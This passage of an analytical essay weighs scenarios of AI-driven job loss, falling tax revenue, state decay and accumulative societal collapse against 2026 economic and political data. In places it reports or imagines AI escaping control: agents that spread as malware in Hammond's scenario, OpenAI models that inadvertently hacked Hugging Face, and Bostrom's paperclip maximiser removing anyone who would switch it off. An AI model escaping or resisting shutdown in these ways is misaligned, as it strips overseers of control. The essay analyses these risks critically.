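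Governments could do a good deal about both problems. Citrini is correct that lower interest rates can't make an obsolete skill valuable again, but a government can also send people money. The usual objection, that this causes inflation, is weak when prices are falling. Citrini also notes that the United States accepted deficits of 15% during COVID. The scenario therefore depends on politicians staying deadlocked through a recession and a market crash, with a presidential election approaching. That could happen, but it would be as much a political failure as a consequence of AI.

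Flight's best argument is that AI would take time to replace office workers. Companies usually adopt a new technology slowly, then quickly, then slowly again once most of them have it. Replacing office workers on the scale Citrini imagines would take far more computing power than AI uses today, and that demand would push up the price of computing until, for some tasks, a person was cheaper. This would slow the replacement but might not stop it. Korinek and Suh also expect computing power to earn very high returns at first, then only ordinary ones once companies have built enough.

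A slower possibility is that the technology succeeds but workers wait decades to benefit. In late 18th- and early 19th-century Britain, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who had described it. Lichtenberg reports that Allen thinks a second pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. Such a pause can happen without a crash or idle profits, so Flight's objections don't rule it out.

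### Citrini's dates and the 2026 figures

The first dates in Citrini's scenario have now passed. Job openings rose to 7.74 million, the most since May 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). Citrini had imagined them falling below 5.5 million in October 2026. There were about 1.1 openings for each unemployed person, whereas Citrini had imagined about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening. Finance and professional services led the increase, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026), though Citrini had expected openings for office workers to collapse.

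The job market is harder for people who don't yet have a job. Employers hired 5.37 million people in October, slightly fewer than in September, and the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026) describes a "low-fire, low-hire" economy in which newcomers can struggle to find work. The information sector, which includes software and media companies, does resemble the scenario. NDTV Profit puts its October layoff rate at 2.7%, the highest on record except at the start of the pandemic.

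Unemployment fell to 4% in November, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). But employers also cut 6,000 jobs, so the month was worse than that figure suggests. International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that the labour force had shrunk by about a million in a year, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Economists suggest retirement and tighter immigration as reasons for the shrinkage. If AI were driving large numbers of people out of work, more of those outside the labour force would presumably say they wanted a job, but the number who did fell by 547,000 to 5.5 million.

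The AI boom has also created manual jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 between January and October, partly because of a surge in building data centres. In Korinek and Suh's terms, this building is capital accumulation, which currently requires many workers.

Citrini was closer on growth. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI explains much of this. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the first estimate showed investment in computers and related equipment growing at a rate of 37.4%. But households were buying too, so very little of this is "ghost GDP" so far. The Rio Times'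 *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) puts the growth in consumer spending at 4.2%, though spending barely changed in October.

Worryingly, hourly wages rose by only 3% in the year to November, which the Los Angeles Times calls the smallest gain in almost six years. Prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, according to the Rio Times, so an average hour's wage probably buys slightly less than it did a year ago. Hourly compensation, a broader measure that includes benefits, rose by 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Yet labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That level isn't comparable with Citrini's 46%, because this series covers businesses outside farming and Citrini's figure is a share of GDP, but the two measures are moving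 in the same direction.

Bond investors are not behaving as if a slump were coming. In the scenario, the yield on ten-year US government debt starts falling in October 2026, from 4.3% towards 3.2%, because investors expect weak spending. The actual yield was 5.04% in early December, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the Federal Reserve would probably raise interest rates to fight inflation.

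These figures look more like the early part of an Engels' pause than the start of Citrini's spiral. They also suggest that AI has not yet replaced much work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows that productivity rose by 2.1% over the year, which is about the average since late 2019. Citrini's timetable was clearly too fast. Its mechanism has been tested less, because most of the damage in its scenario comes in 2027 and 2028, and because Korinek and Suh's model would also produce a healthy labour market shortly before a collapse. The economist Samuel Tombs told the Los Angeles Times that he expects job growth to slow in early 2027, partly because companies will use AI for work that people used to do.

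### When would tax revenue fall?

Citrini describes federal revenue as essentially a tax on human time. In an example with invented numbers, total output is 100. Workers earn 60 and pay 30% of it in tax, and owners of capital earn 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners, for a total of 24.

AI then doubles output to 200 while workers' income falls to 40. At the same rates, workers pay 12. The owners now earn 160 and pay 24, so revenue *rises* to 36. If *r* is the rate the owners really pay, revenue falls below its old level only when

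12 + 160r < 24, or r < 7.5%

A public budget therefore fails only if wages fall and capital also escapes taxation. In the example, owners would have to avoid more than half of the tax they owe.

The effect on revenue depends on growth. If workers' income fell to 40 while output stayed at 100, revenue would drop to 21, and output would have to rise to 120 to restore it. This helps explain Citrini's 12% shortfall. At the tax rates in the example, cutting labour's share from 56% to 46% would lower revenue by about 6% if output stayed the same. The rest would have to come from untaxed profits or from a smaller economy than forecasters had expected. Citrini includes a recession, so its figure is believable, but the recession would then account for as much of the lost revenue as automation would.

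The government would also have more people to support. In the example, workers' income after tax falls from 42 to 28. If the government made up the missing 14 and kept its original spending of 24, it would need 38, which is 2 more than the 36 it collects. Raising the owners' tax rate from 15% to 16.25% would cover the difference. That is a small increase for people whose income has quadrupled, but it would only work if the government could enforce it.

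The owners of capital might avoid tax in several ordinary ways. A company can report its profits in a country with low taxes. If it can deduct the cost of new data centres immediately, it may show little taxable profit while it keeps expanding. Shareholders often owe nothing on gains in their shares until they sell. Countries that want data centres may offer tax exemptions, and their neighbours may then feel obliged to match them. Governments already tolerate this, but it would cost them far more if capital earned 80% of all income, as it does at the end of the example, instead of 40%.

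Some governments would be in trouble sooner than others. The US government can print the dollars it owes, but a state or city can't. In Citrini's scenario, investors start to doubt that US states that rely on income tax can repay their debt, while states without an income tax do fine. A national government might therefore look solvent while state and local governments cut schools and police forces.

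### Carvalho's path from concentration to broken democracy

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, gives a reason why governments might fail to tax the owners of AI. Carvalho considers this extreme outcome possible but not the most likely.

In this scenario, governments that badly need growth and fear falling behind their rivals give AI companies lighter rules. This advantage helps the companies buy up businesses in energy, logistics and other industries, until an "AI black hole" has absorbed a large part of the world economy. The companies also become partners of the state because AI matters to national security. By then they can punish a country or a competitor by cutting off its access to AI.

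Carvalho's scenario resembles Drago and Laine's intelligence curse. Carvalho thinks the wealthy would try to undo reforms such as public education and would have no reason to pay for a basic income. Ordinary people would also learn fewer skills, since they couldn't compete with AI and would know few people who had succeeded by studying. Human productivity would then collapse, and GDP might shrink dramatically instead of growing rapidly.

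The first part depends on AI companies staying well ahead of their competitors, as Carvalho acknowledges. If rivals could offer something almost as good within a few months, a company that cut off a customer would lose that customer to them. Governments can also block mergers, and Carvalho recommends competition policy for this reason. Concentration might make taxes easier to collect, because five enormous companies are easier to audit than five million small ones. But enormous companies also have more to gain from changing the law. In the tax example, halving the rate on capital would save its owners 12, which is half of the government's original budget, so they could spend a great deal on lobbying and still make a profit.

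Carvalho's claim that the wealthy would have no reason to support a basic income is too strong. In the example, compensating workers in full would raise the owners' tax rate by only 1.25 percentage points, which might seem a reasonable price for avoiding riots. Carvalho also doesn't explain how the wealthy would get their way in a democracy, where parents who saw their schools closing could vote against it. To win, the wealthy would need some control over elections, courts or the police, and owning most of the economy doesn't automatically provide that. The partnership between AI companies and the security services is their likeliest way to get it, which makes it the part of Carvalho's story most worth watching.

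Human productivity could collapse without any plot by the wealthy, but the effect on GDP would depend on timing. Suppose people in the invented economy from the table become half as productive. Output falls by 39% if machines can do 70% of tasks, because the remaining tasks still need people, but by less than 5% if machines can do everything. The dangerous period is therefore the one before machines can do everything, when people have stopped training for jobs that AI cannot yet do, like the student who gave up on radiology. Output and tax revenue would then fall together, and even if the government raised taxes on capital, training new radiologists would take years.

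## Could states break up before the most powerful AI arrives?

A government could keep its tax revenue and still lose most of its role if other organisations became better at its work. The economist Samuel Hammond thinks AI could do this to slow-moving governments well before anyone builds a superintelligence. He explains why in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace.

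### How cheaper bargaining and monitoring could shrink the state

Hammond begins with the economist Ronald Coase's theory of why companies employ people instead of buying every service from contractors. Finding a contractor, agreeing on terms and checking the work all cost money. Economists call these expenses transaction costs, and when they are high, it is cheaper to do the work in-house under a manager.

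Hammond thinks governments exist partly for the same reason. Suppose 200 households want to share the cost of a flood wall, and every pair has to reach an agreement. (All the figures are invented.) That makes 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 agreements. If each takes $50 worth of somebody's time, the bargaining would cost $995,000, and it would be cheaper to pay the city $200,000 to organise everything. If AI agents could settle each agreement for 50 cents, the bargaining would cost $9,950, and the households could manage without the city.

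People might still need the state to deal with a household that leaves the others to pay, since easier bargaining doesn't remove the temptation to do that. The power to make people contribute has always been one of the main reasons for having a state, and Hammond's theory explains that power less well than it explains the state's paperwork.

His best evidence concerns monitoring. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905, when railways and telegraph lines reached different parts of the country at different times. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant officials. Before that, the government had relied on small groups of people who trusted one another personally.

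Cheaper monitoring made the American state bigger, but Hammond gives two reasons why AI might do the opposite. Companies adopt new technology faster than governments, and liberal constitutions restrict governments more than they restrict companies. For example, suppose AI could tell almost perfectly whether someone was lying. The Fifth Amendment would stop an American court from forcing a defendant to take the test. But an employer could secretly run it on a recording of a worker's face, and a law against lie detectors at work would be nearly impossible to enforce. Hammond therefore expects liberal governments to weaken relative to the rest of society. He thinks a state like China's, which has fewer such restrictions, could become stronger.

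His small-scale example of this is ride-hailing. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and much of the regulation passed from a public commission to the ratings systems of Uber and Lyft. But after a few years the city took back much of its control by capping the number of ride-hailing cars and setting minimum pay for their drivers.

### The printing press and the English Civil War

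Hammond expects AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press. In the first Foundation for American Innovation essay, he points out that Europeans had been printing books for about two centuries when the English Civil War began, but that the number of printed works rose sharply around that time. Print helped religious dissenters find one another and organise against the Church, while Parliament was challenging the king's authority. Hammond sees similar forces in revolts organised over the internet. He concedes that the immediate causes of the war were "complex and manifold".

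Historians would probably accept that printing mattered, since the many pamphlets of the early 1640s helped people choose sides. But they would object to Hammond's order of events. Hammond says that legal controls on the press all but collapsed in 1643, a year after the fighting started. The controls had collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that enforced them. In 1643 Parliament brought licensing back, and John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* in protest. The free press was therefore at least as much a result of the political crisis as a cause of it. Most explanations of the war also give more weight to religion, royal taxes, and rebellions in Scotland and Ireland than to printing. The Dutch had a freer press than the English in those decades and no civil war.

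Printing also helped to build states. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, note that printing made administrative records easier to keep, which helped governments to centralise. They argue that the strong states that emerged from Europe's religious wars later made it possible to limit power through constitutions. Hammond adds in his second essay that the new states raised armies and threatened their neighbours, who had to do the same or be conquered. If the comparison holds, upheaval will be followed by stronger government, but in Europe the whole process took well over a century.

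### Hammond's scenario, from 2024 to 2045

The third Foundation for American Innovation essay describes what Hammond thinks will happen if the US government hardly changes. He calls it informed speculation for planning purposes.

Between 2024 and 2027, machines produce most of what is on the internet, and people no longer know what to believe. Several AI agents escape and spread between computers as malware. Governments rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications, and people move their conversations to private channels.

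AGI arrives by about 2029. It can learn an office job by watching someone do it, so companies no longer need expensive projects to automate their work. Many businesses fail. The remaining office workers either direct large teams of AIs for excellent pay or work under close surveillance, unless they have a patron or a famous name. AI lobbyists flood Congress with messages. The government makes AI companies test their most powerful models, which turn out to be easy to control.

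Public agencies start to fail between 2032 and 2035. Three people with a team of AIs can now build a company worth billions, and regulators can't keep track of the new activity. New drugs pile up at the Food and Drug Administration, so states pass laws that let patients bypass it. Tax revenue falls, partly because AI accountants make everybody's returns too complicated to audit. Courts get so many AI-assisted lawsuits that they must ration hearings. Companies and individuals turn to private arbitration, where an AI judge can read all the evidence and decide a case in an afternoon.

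Private security follows in the late 2030s. Neighbourhoods buy drones and link their doorbell cameras into a network that recognises known burglars by the way they walk. Families leave the public schools for AI tutors and high-tech boarding schools. The federal government hands its administrative work to contractors, and by then it couldn't build its own cloud computing system.

Hammond's model for this private security is the airport, where passengers must agree to searches they would hate in the street. He thinks only a few people need to misuse AI for the practice to spread. In 2001, 19 hijackers were enough to change airport security for everyone, and most of the measures stayed in place after the fear faded.

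By the 2040s, many cities have given up their charters and become companies, which pay for security out of land rents. They scan every car at checkpoints and test the sewage for engineered germs. Militias and drug cartels roam outside the cities. Strong countries use AI to conquer failed neighbours. The United States would count as a failed state except for its scattered small jurisdictions, some of which do very well. Its army mostly fights enemies at home. Computing is so cheap that the government can't enforce its rules on AI, and the private owners of networks decide who may run what.

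The story ends shortly before 2045 in Solano County, California, which has become a self-governing city for rich AI engineers. They have just finished training a superintelligence. They know it could be dangerous, but they are proud and curious and want to turn it on. Hammond suggests that no one will stop them.

Most of the steps are easy to believe, because private arbitration, gated communities and government contractors already exist. The ending, in which nobody stops the engineers, is harder to accept. Hammond argued in his second essay that small independent jurisdictions get conquered or merge, which is why Europe has nation-states. His American jurisdictions avoid this, presumably because the country still has an army. An army that can keep foreign powers out of America could surely shut down one data centre, especially in a county with a large air force base. The government would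 have to be unaware of the engineers, or too dependent on them to act.

The scenario also requires about twenty years without serious reform, but Hammond expects some countries with parliamentary governments and high public trust to rebuild their civil services in time. He thinks the United States will be slower because of judicial review, the Senate filibuster, procurement rules and public-sector unions.

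### How the dates compare with 2026

Only the first period is nearly over, and parts of it have come true. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports several recent security breaches involving advanced AI. In one, in July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner. The breach casts doubt on Hammond's expectation that the most powerful models would be easy to control, although, unlike in the scenario, it did not involve malware spreading on its own.

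AI is ahead of Hammond's timetable. He expected only "weakly agentic" systems and the beginnings of faster science by 2027, but the best models of late 2026 almost match most experts at most work on a computer. He also expected the government to be testing powerful models by about 2031, but US officials have already rejected or pulled back several, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

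Institutions are not failing ahead of Hammond's schedule. AI-assisted lawsuits began to surge about eight years earlier than in his scenario, but the federal courts have kept up so far, and US unemployment is low. This is weak evidence against Hammond, since he didn't expect agencies to start failing until the 2030s. More importantly, he expected institutional failure to catch up slowly with AI's capabilities, but it may not have time to, because very capable AI may arrive while governments still work.

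### Why the order of events matters

Hammond concludes that "the order of AI risks matters". Even if the AI of the next decade kills nobody, it could weaken the institutions people will need when more dangerous AI arrives.

Some invented numbers show the reasoning. Suppose that switching on a superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. A working government would stop 70% of such attempts, and a failed one only 10%. The risk from each attempt is then

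working government: 0.3 × 20% = 6%
failed government: 0.9 × 20% = 18%

The technology is the same in both cases, but the risk is three times as high after the government has failed.

If superintelligence came early, governments would still be working, but engineers would have had less time to make it safe. In the example, early arrival is worse overall only if it raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to more than 60%. Nobody knows the real numbers. But if Hammond is right, slowing AI down is less useful if governments are decaying in the meantime, which is also a reason to repair them during any delay.

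A government that works at the start may still fail within a few years. In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, reposted on the blog slackfeed (2025), Hammond says that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably cause state collapse or a change of regime even in the best case. He thinks the US Congress would have to pass laws at a pace not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

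A fast collapse might be worse for ordinary people than the slow one in the scenario, where private courts, schools and security firms have years to grow before the public ones fail. If everything happened within two or three years, families could lose public courts and police before they had anything to replace them. There is also the opposite danger, that a government that gets very powerful AI while it is still strong might use it to become much stronger.

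### Absent and despotic Leviathans

Bullock and colleagues consider both dangers, using Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that people are free only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally powerful. A state too weak to protect anyone's rights is an absent Leviathan, and one that society is too weak to restrain is a despotic Leviathan. Hammond's second essay contrasts Switzerland, which is both decentralised and orderly, with Afghanistan, where mountains and clan loyalties have kept the state weak.

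AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. The table uses the three levels of government that Bullock and colleagues discuss.

| | Towards a despotic Leviathan | Towards an absent Leviathan |
|---|---|---|
| The official | AI enforces every rule, with nobody to make exceptions | Citizens and companies use AI to hide what they do, or officials can't act on what they find |
| The agency | One central system makes the decisions, and very few people control it | Organisations run by AI do the agency's work faster, and people stop relying on it |
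| The democracy | Whoever controls the AI that sets the agenda or votes for citizens controls the outcome | AI helps people to manipulate elections or organise revolts |

Police officers usually let it go when a car rolls slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction. Tesla's self-driving software learned to make these rolling stops from human drivers, and in 2022 the US road safety regulator made the company recall it. Bullock and colleagues see the recall as an early case of perfect enforcement, in which software makes every small offence visible. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't always apply them. A government that could see every offence would have an excuse to punish almost anyone it disliked.

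But more information doesn't help an official who can't act on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used machine learning to look for fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies the model identified didn't exist. The department still responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for dealing with the results, so better AI would not have made it effective, let alone despotic.

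In an agency, the danger comes from what scholars call a system-level bureaucracy, in which software makes the decisions and there are few or no case workers. An AGI could extend this to work that needs judgement by running a copy of itself for each case. That might be fairer than the present system. The US tax authority's current software picks out poor families who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for it to check, whereas an AGI could also audit the rich. But a minister who wanted to punish political opponents would no longer need the cooperation of hundreds of tax inspectors, and might only have to change the system's instructions.

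Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could vote or comment on policies for them. They think it would be reasonable for citizens who were too busy to take part to rely on a twin that was right 99% of the time. If the twins' mistakes were random, they would mostly cancel out among millions of voters. But if one company built all the twins and their mistakes all favored one candidate, flipping 1% of the votes would change the margin in a two-candidate race by two percentage points, enough to decide a close election.

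A country could suffer from both problems at once, with police who watch everybody and a pension office that has stopped answering letters. Bullock and colleagues treat the two Leviathans as opposite directions, which makes this combination easy to overlook. AI companies are also hard to place in the theory. They are part of society, so their growth should make society stronger relative to the state, but the public may have no more control over them than over a despotic government.

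### Can the US government still control AI companies?

Two events in 2026 tested the US government's power over AI companies. One was a dispute over Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk in March. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors to stop using them in their work for the department.

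Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. A California judge ruled in the company's favour in August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it, two to one. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation even without any bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

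The ruling gives the government a great deal of power. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivering it. The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates, which almost every software company can do. The National Law Review points out that on this reading, a supplier could be a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that the government disliked.

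The government gave an order, the company went to court instead of ignoring it, and the order stands while the case continues, so this doesn't look like an absent Leviathan. Henderson warns about the despotic kind. The courts may yet narrow the ruling. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this request on 18 November. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

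The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not make Anthropic remove the restrictions, which was what it had originally wanted. The ban did not ruin the company either. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, and that it then raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, more than any company had before.

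In the other event, VandeHei reports, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they might be able to with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused.

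In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Khaleej Times took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

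The companies therefore seem to have accepted the government's wishes about secrecy but declined its request to stop, which is much more like a negotiation between equals than a regulator giving orders. VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, in what he calls something like "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the state is stronger than it looks, but it is hard to judge by how much because he doesn't name the models that officials rejected or say what legal power they used. Secrecy also prevents voters and judges from checking whether officials use this power well.

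Both events also show how much the government needs these companies. The military used Claude in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities", so it could evidently stop. But in May he described Anthropic's flaw-finding Mythos model as a separate matter for the whole government. The ban covers only work for the Pentagon, so other departments can still use Anthropic's products.

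The government also depends on the companies for information. It learned about the weaknesses in encryption because the companies reported them. VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models, and that the companies are responsible for their own security. This is already a little like the late 2030s that Hammond describes, when the government still has some real abilities but borrows most of them from the private sector.

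Competition among AI companies probably helps the government more than any of its legal powers do. The Pentagon could ban Anthropic and turn to OpenAI or Google instead. If one company had a model that nobody else could match, banning it would leave the military with worse software than the company's remaining customers, and possibly worse than the military's enemies. The government would then have to choose between seizing the model and accepting the company's terms.

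Most other governments have less power than this. They can refuse to buy a model, or ban it from their own markets, but they cannot inspect an unreleased one in San Francisco.

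## Would separate failures add up to a general collapse, or would people stop them?

A country can survive an overloaded court, a bad decade for wages or a weak regulator, because people can usually turn to another institution. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks AI could damage so many institutions at once that people would run out of alternatives. Her critics reply that people would resist long before then.

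### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this decisive risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips takes whatever resources it can use and removes anyone who might switch it off.

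Accumulative risk is slower. In this scenario, AI causes many lesser harms that gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The harms may come from unrelated systems, such as a trading program, a chatbot and a face-recognition camera, none of which could cause a catastrophe alone. Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it leaves most institutions running, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in breakdown.

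She compares the process to climate change, in which no single emission matters much. Regulators could easily miss it because they tend to assess one product or one kind of risk at a time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with individual users, who may be harmed by months of chatbot replies that are each acceptable on their own.

### The "perfect storm"

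Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants help run homes, cities and companies, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Six kinds of harm, whose initials spell MISTER, have been building up. She explains only some of the links in the table's last column, and the others are a likely way to complete her account.

| Harm | The situation in 2040 | How it weakens the rest |
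|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI fits propaganda to each person, and fakes make rational public debate almost impossible | Voters can't agree on what to do about the other problems |
| Insecurity | Attackers use networks of hijacked household devices against power grids, and small laboratories design deadlier germs | Every attack gives governments a reason to watch people more closely |
| Surveillance | Democracies spy on their citizens much as dictatorships do | People censor themselves, so officials hear less about their own mistakes |
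| Loss of trust | People lose faith in their rulers and can't tell a real message from a fake | Fewer people follow official advice in an emergency |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income, and anger grows |
| Rights infringement | AI systems single people out unfairly, and nobody has to explain why | The people affected have less reason to defend the institutions that do this |

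The world economy has also split into American and Chinese blocs with separate technology and competing digital currencies, so the cooperation needed to respond to a global crisis no longer exists.

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that they hinder efforts to restore order. AI systems that made minor errors in normal conditions now make serious ones, and the failures spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

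Every step in the scenario is believable, but the trigger doesn't fit the argument very well. Kasirzadeh says that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, yet an attack that blacked out three continents would be by far the largest in history and might devastate a healthy society too. The scenario would support her argument better if it compared two countries, one weakened by AI and one not, and the same ordinary blackout ruined only the first.

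One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within a year or two.

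The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is a reason to monitor them, and suggests simulating how they combine. But she hasn't built such a simulation or explained how anyone would know that a society was close to the threshold.

### Shared weaknesses and spreading failures

Several institutions can fail together for two reasons. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure, in which the same weakness brings down several services under similar conditions, from propagation, in which one service fails because another it depended on has failed.

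A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused a common-mode failure on 19 July 2024, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and broadcasters all had trouble that morning because they had installed the same software, not because the failure spread from one to another.

In the North American blackout of August 2003, local failures spread across the power grid. Power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down, while a software fault kept control room operators from noticing. Other lines took on the extra load and shut down in turn, until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

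AI could make both kinds of failure worse. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) warns of a monoculture, in which operators of critical infrastructure all rely on one model and so share its faults. An expert on food and water security similarly says in *Expert Assessment* (2025) that relying too much on any one farming technique reduces resilience, which comes from having a variety of crops and methods.

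A monoculture is hard to detect by checking its members separately. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 2% chance of a computer failure in a given year. (The figures are invented.) The expected number of failures is

10 × 0.02 = 0.2

whether the hospitals use ten different systems or all use the same one. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, expected losses add up in this way even when the events are connected. But the worst case changes completely. With independent systems, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in 100 million billion. If they share one system and its faults, the chance is 2%. An inspector who visited each hospital would find the same level of risk in both cases.

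Propagation depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If that number averages *m*, and *m* is below 1, then one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

With *m* at 0.5, the total is 2. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.98 it is 50. Once *m* reaches 1, the only limit is the number of organisations left to fail. This steep rise is the best argument for taking accumulative risk seriously. Companies could spend years cutting spare stock and backup staff, and so push *m* from 0.5 to 0.98, and hardly anyone would notice until an ordinary accident did 25 times as much damage as it would have before.

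But people repaired the damage in both real cases. Most of those affected by the 2003 blackout had power again within two days, and most of the computers that crashed in 2024 were working again within about a week. Engineers went to work, believed what their colleagues told them and expected to be paid. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society can keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to organise them. AI harms would add up to a general collapse only if they damaged people's ability to organise repairs as well as the services themselves. Trust is therefore a more important part of Kasirzadeh's account than the 40% job losses.

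### What past collapses suggest

Tainter's theory is mainly about this sort of declining return, in which societies add complexity until each addition costs more than it brings in. In his account of Rome, plunder paid for the early conquests, but defending the empire later cost more and more. Emperors reduced the silver in their coins, and by the 260s the main silver coin was less than 5% silver. Taxes rose, farmers abandoned land, and many people in the western provinces did little to save Rome. For them, collapse was partly a way to stop paying for an empire that no longer helped them.

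AI might postpone this problem by making administration cheap, but it might also add to it if each side in every dispute needs AI to keep up with the other. Self-represented lawsuits in US federal courts already generate more paperwork than they did before AI, though more people are also winning settlements. If the paperwork kept growing but the settlements did not, that would be an example of the diminishing returns Tainter describes.

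Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at Cambridge, puts more emphasis on inequality. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, according to the interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’*. The publisher, Penguin Random House, describes a "Goliath" as a large society built on a collection of hierarchies. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp says early settlements started out egalitarian, became more unequal as those with power gained more of it, and often began to collapse once inequality was high. He also thinks democracy makes societies more durable, and told an audience at Stanford University (2026) that ordinary people should have more say over new technologies.

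Inequality alone can't explain when a society collapses, because most large states in history were very unequal, including some that lasted for centuries. Still, if Kemp is right, the concentration of wealth in Kasirzadeh's scenario would be a warning sign in itself.

Kemp claims that collapses "have usually been a good thing for most people", as the abstract of NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023) puts it. Peasants who no longer paid an emperor's taxes could eat more of what they grew. *The People's History of Collapse* adds that historians have relied on records left by nobles and officials, who had the most to lose. But comparing living standards before and after a collapse leaves out anyone who died in between, and a smaller population has more land per person. The southern Maya cities lost most of their inhabitants, some of whom were presumably worse off.

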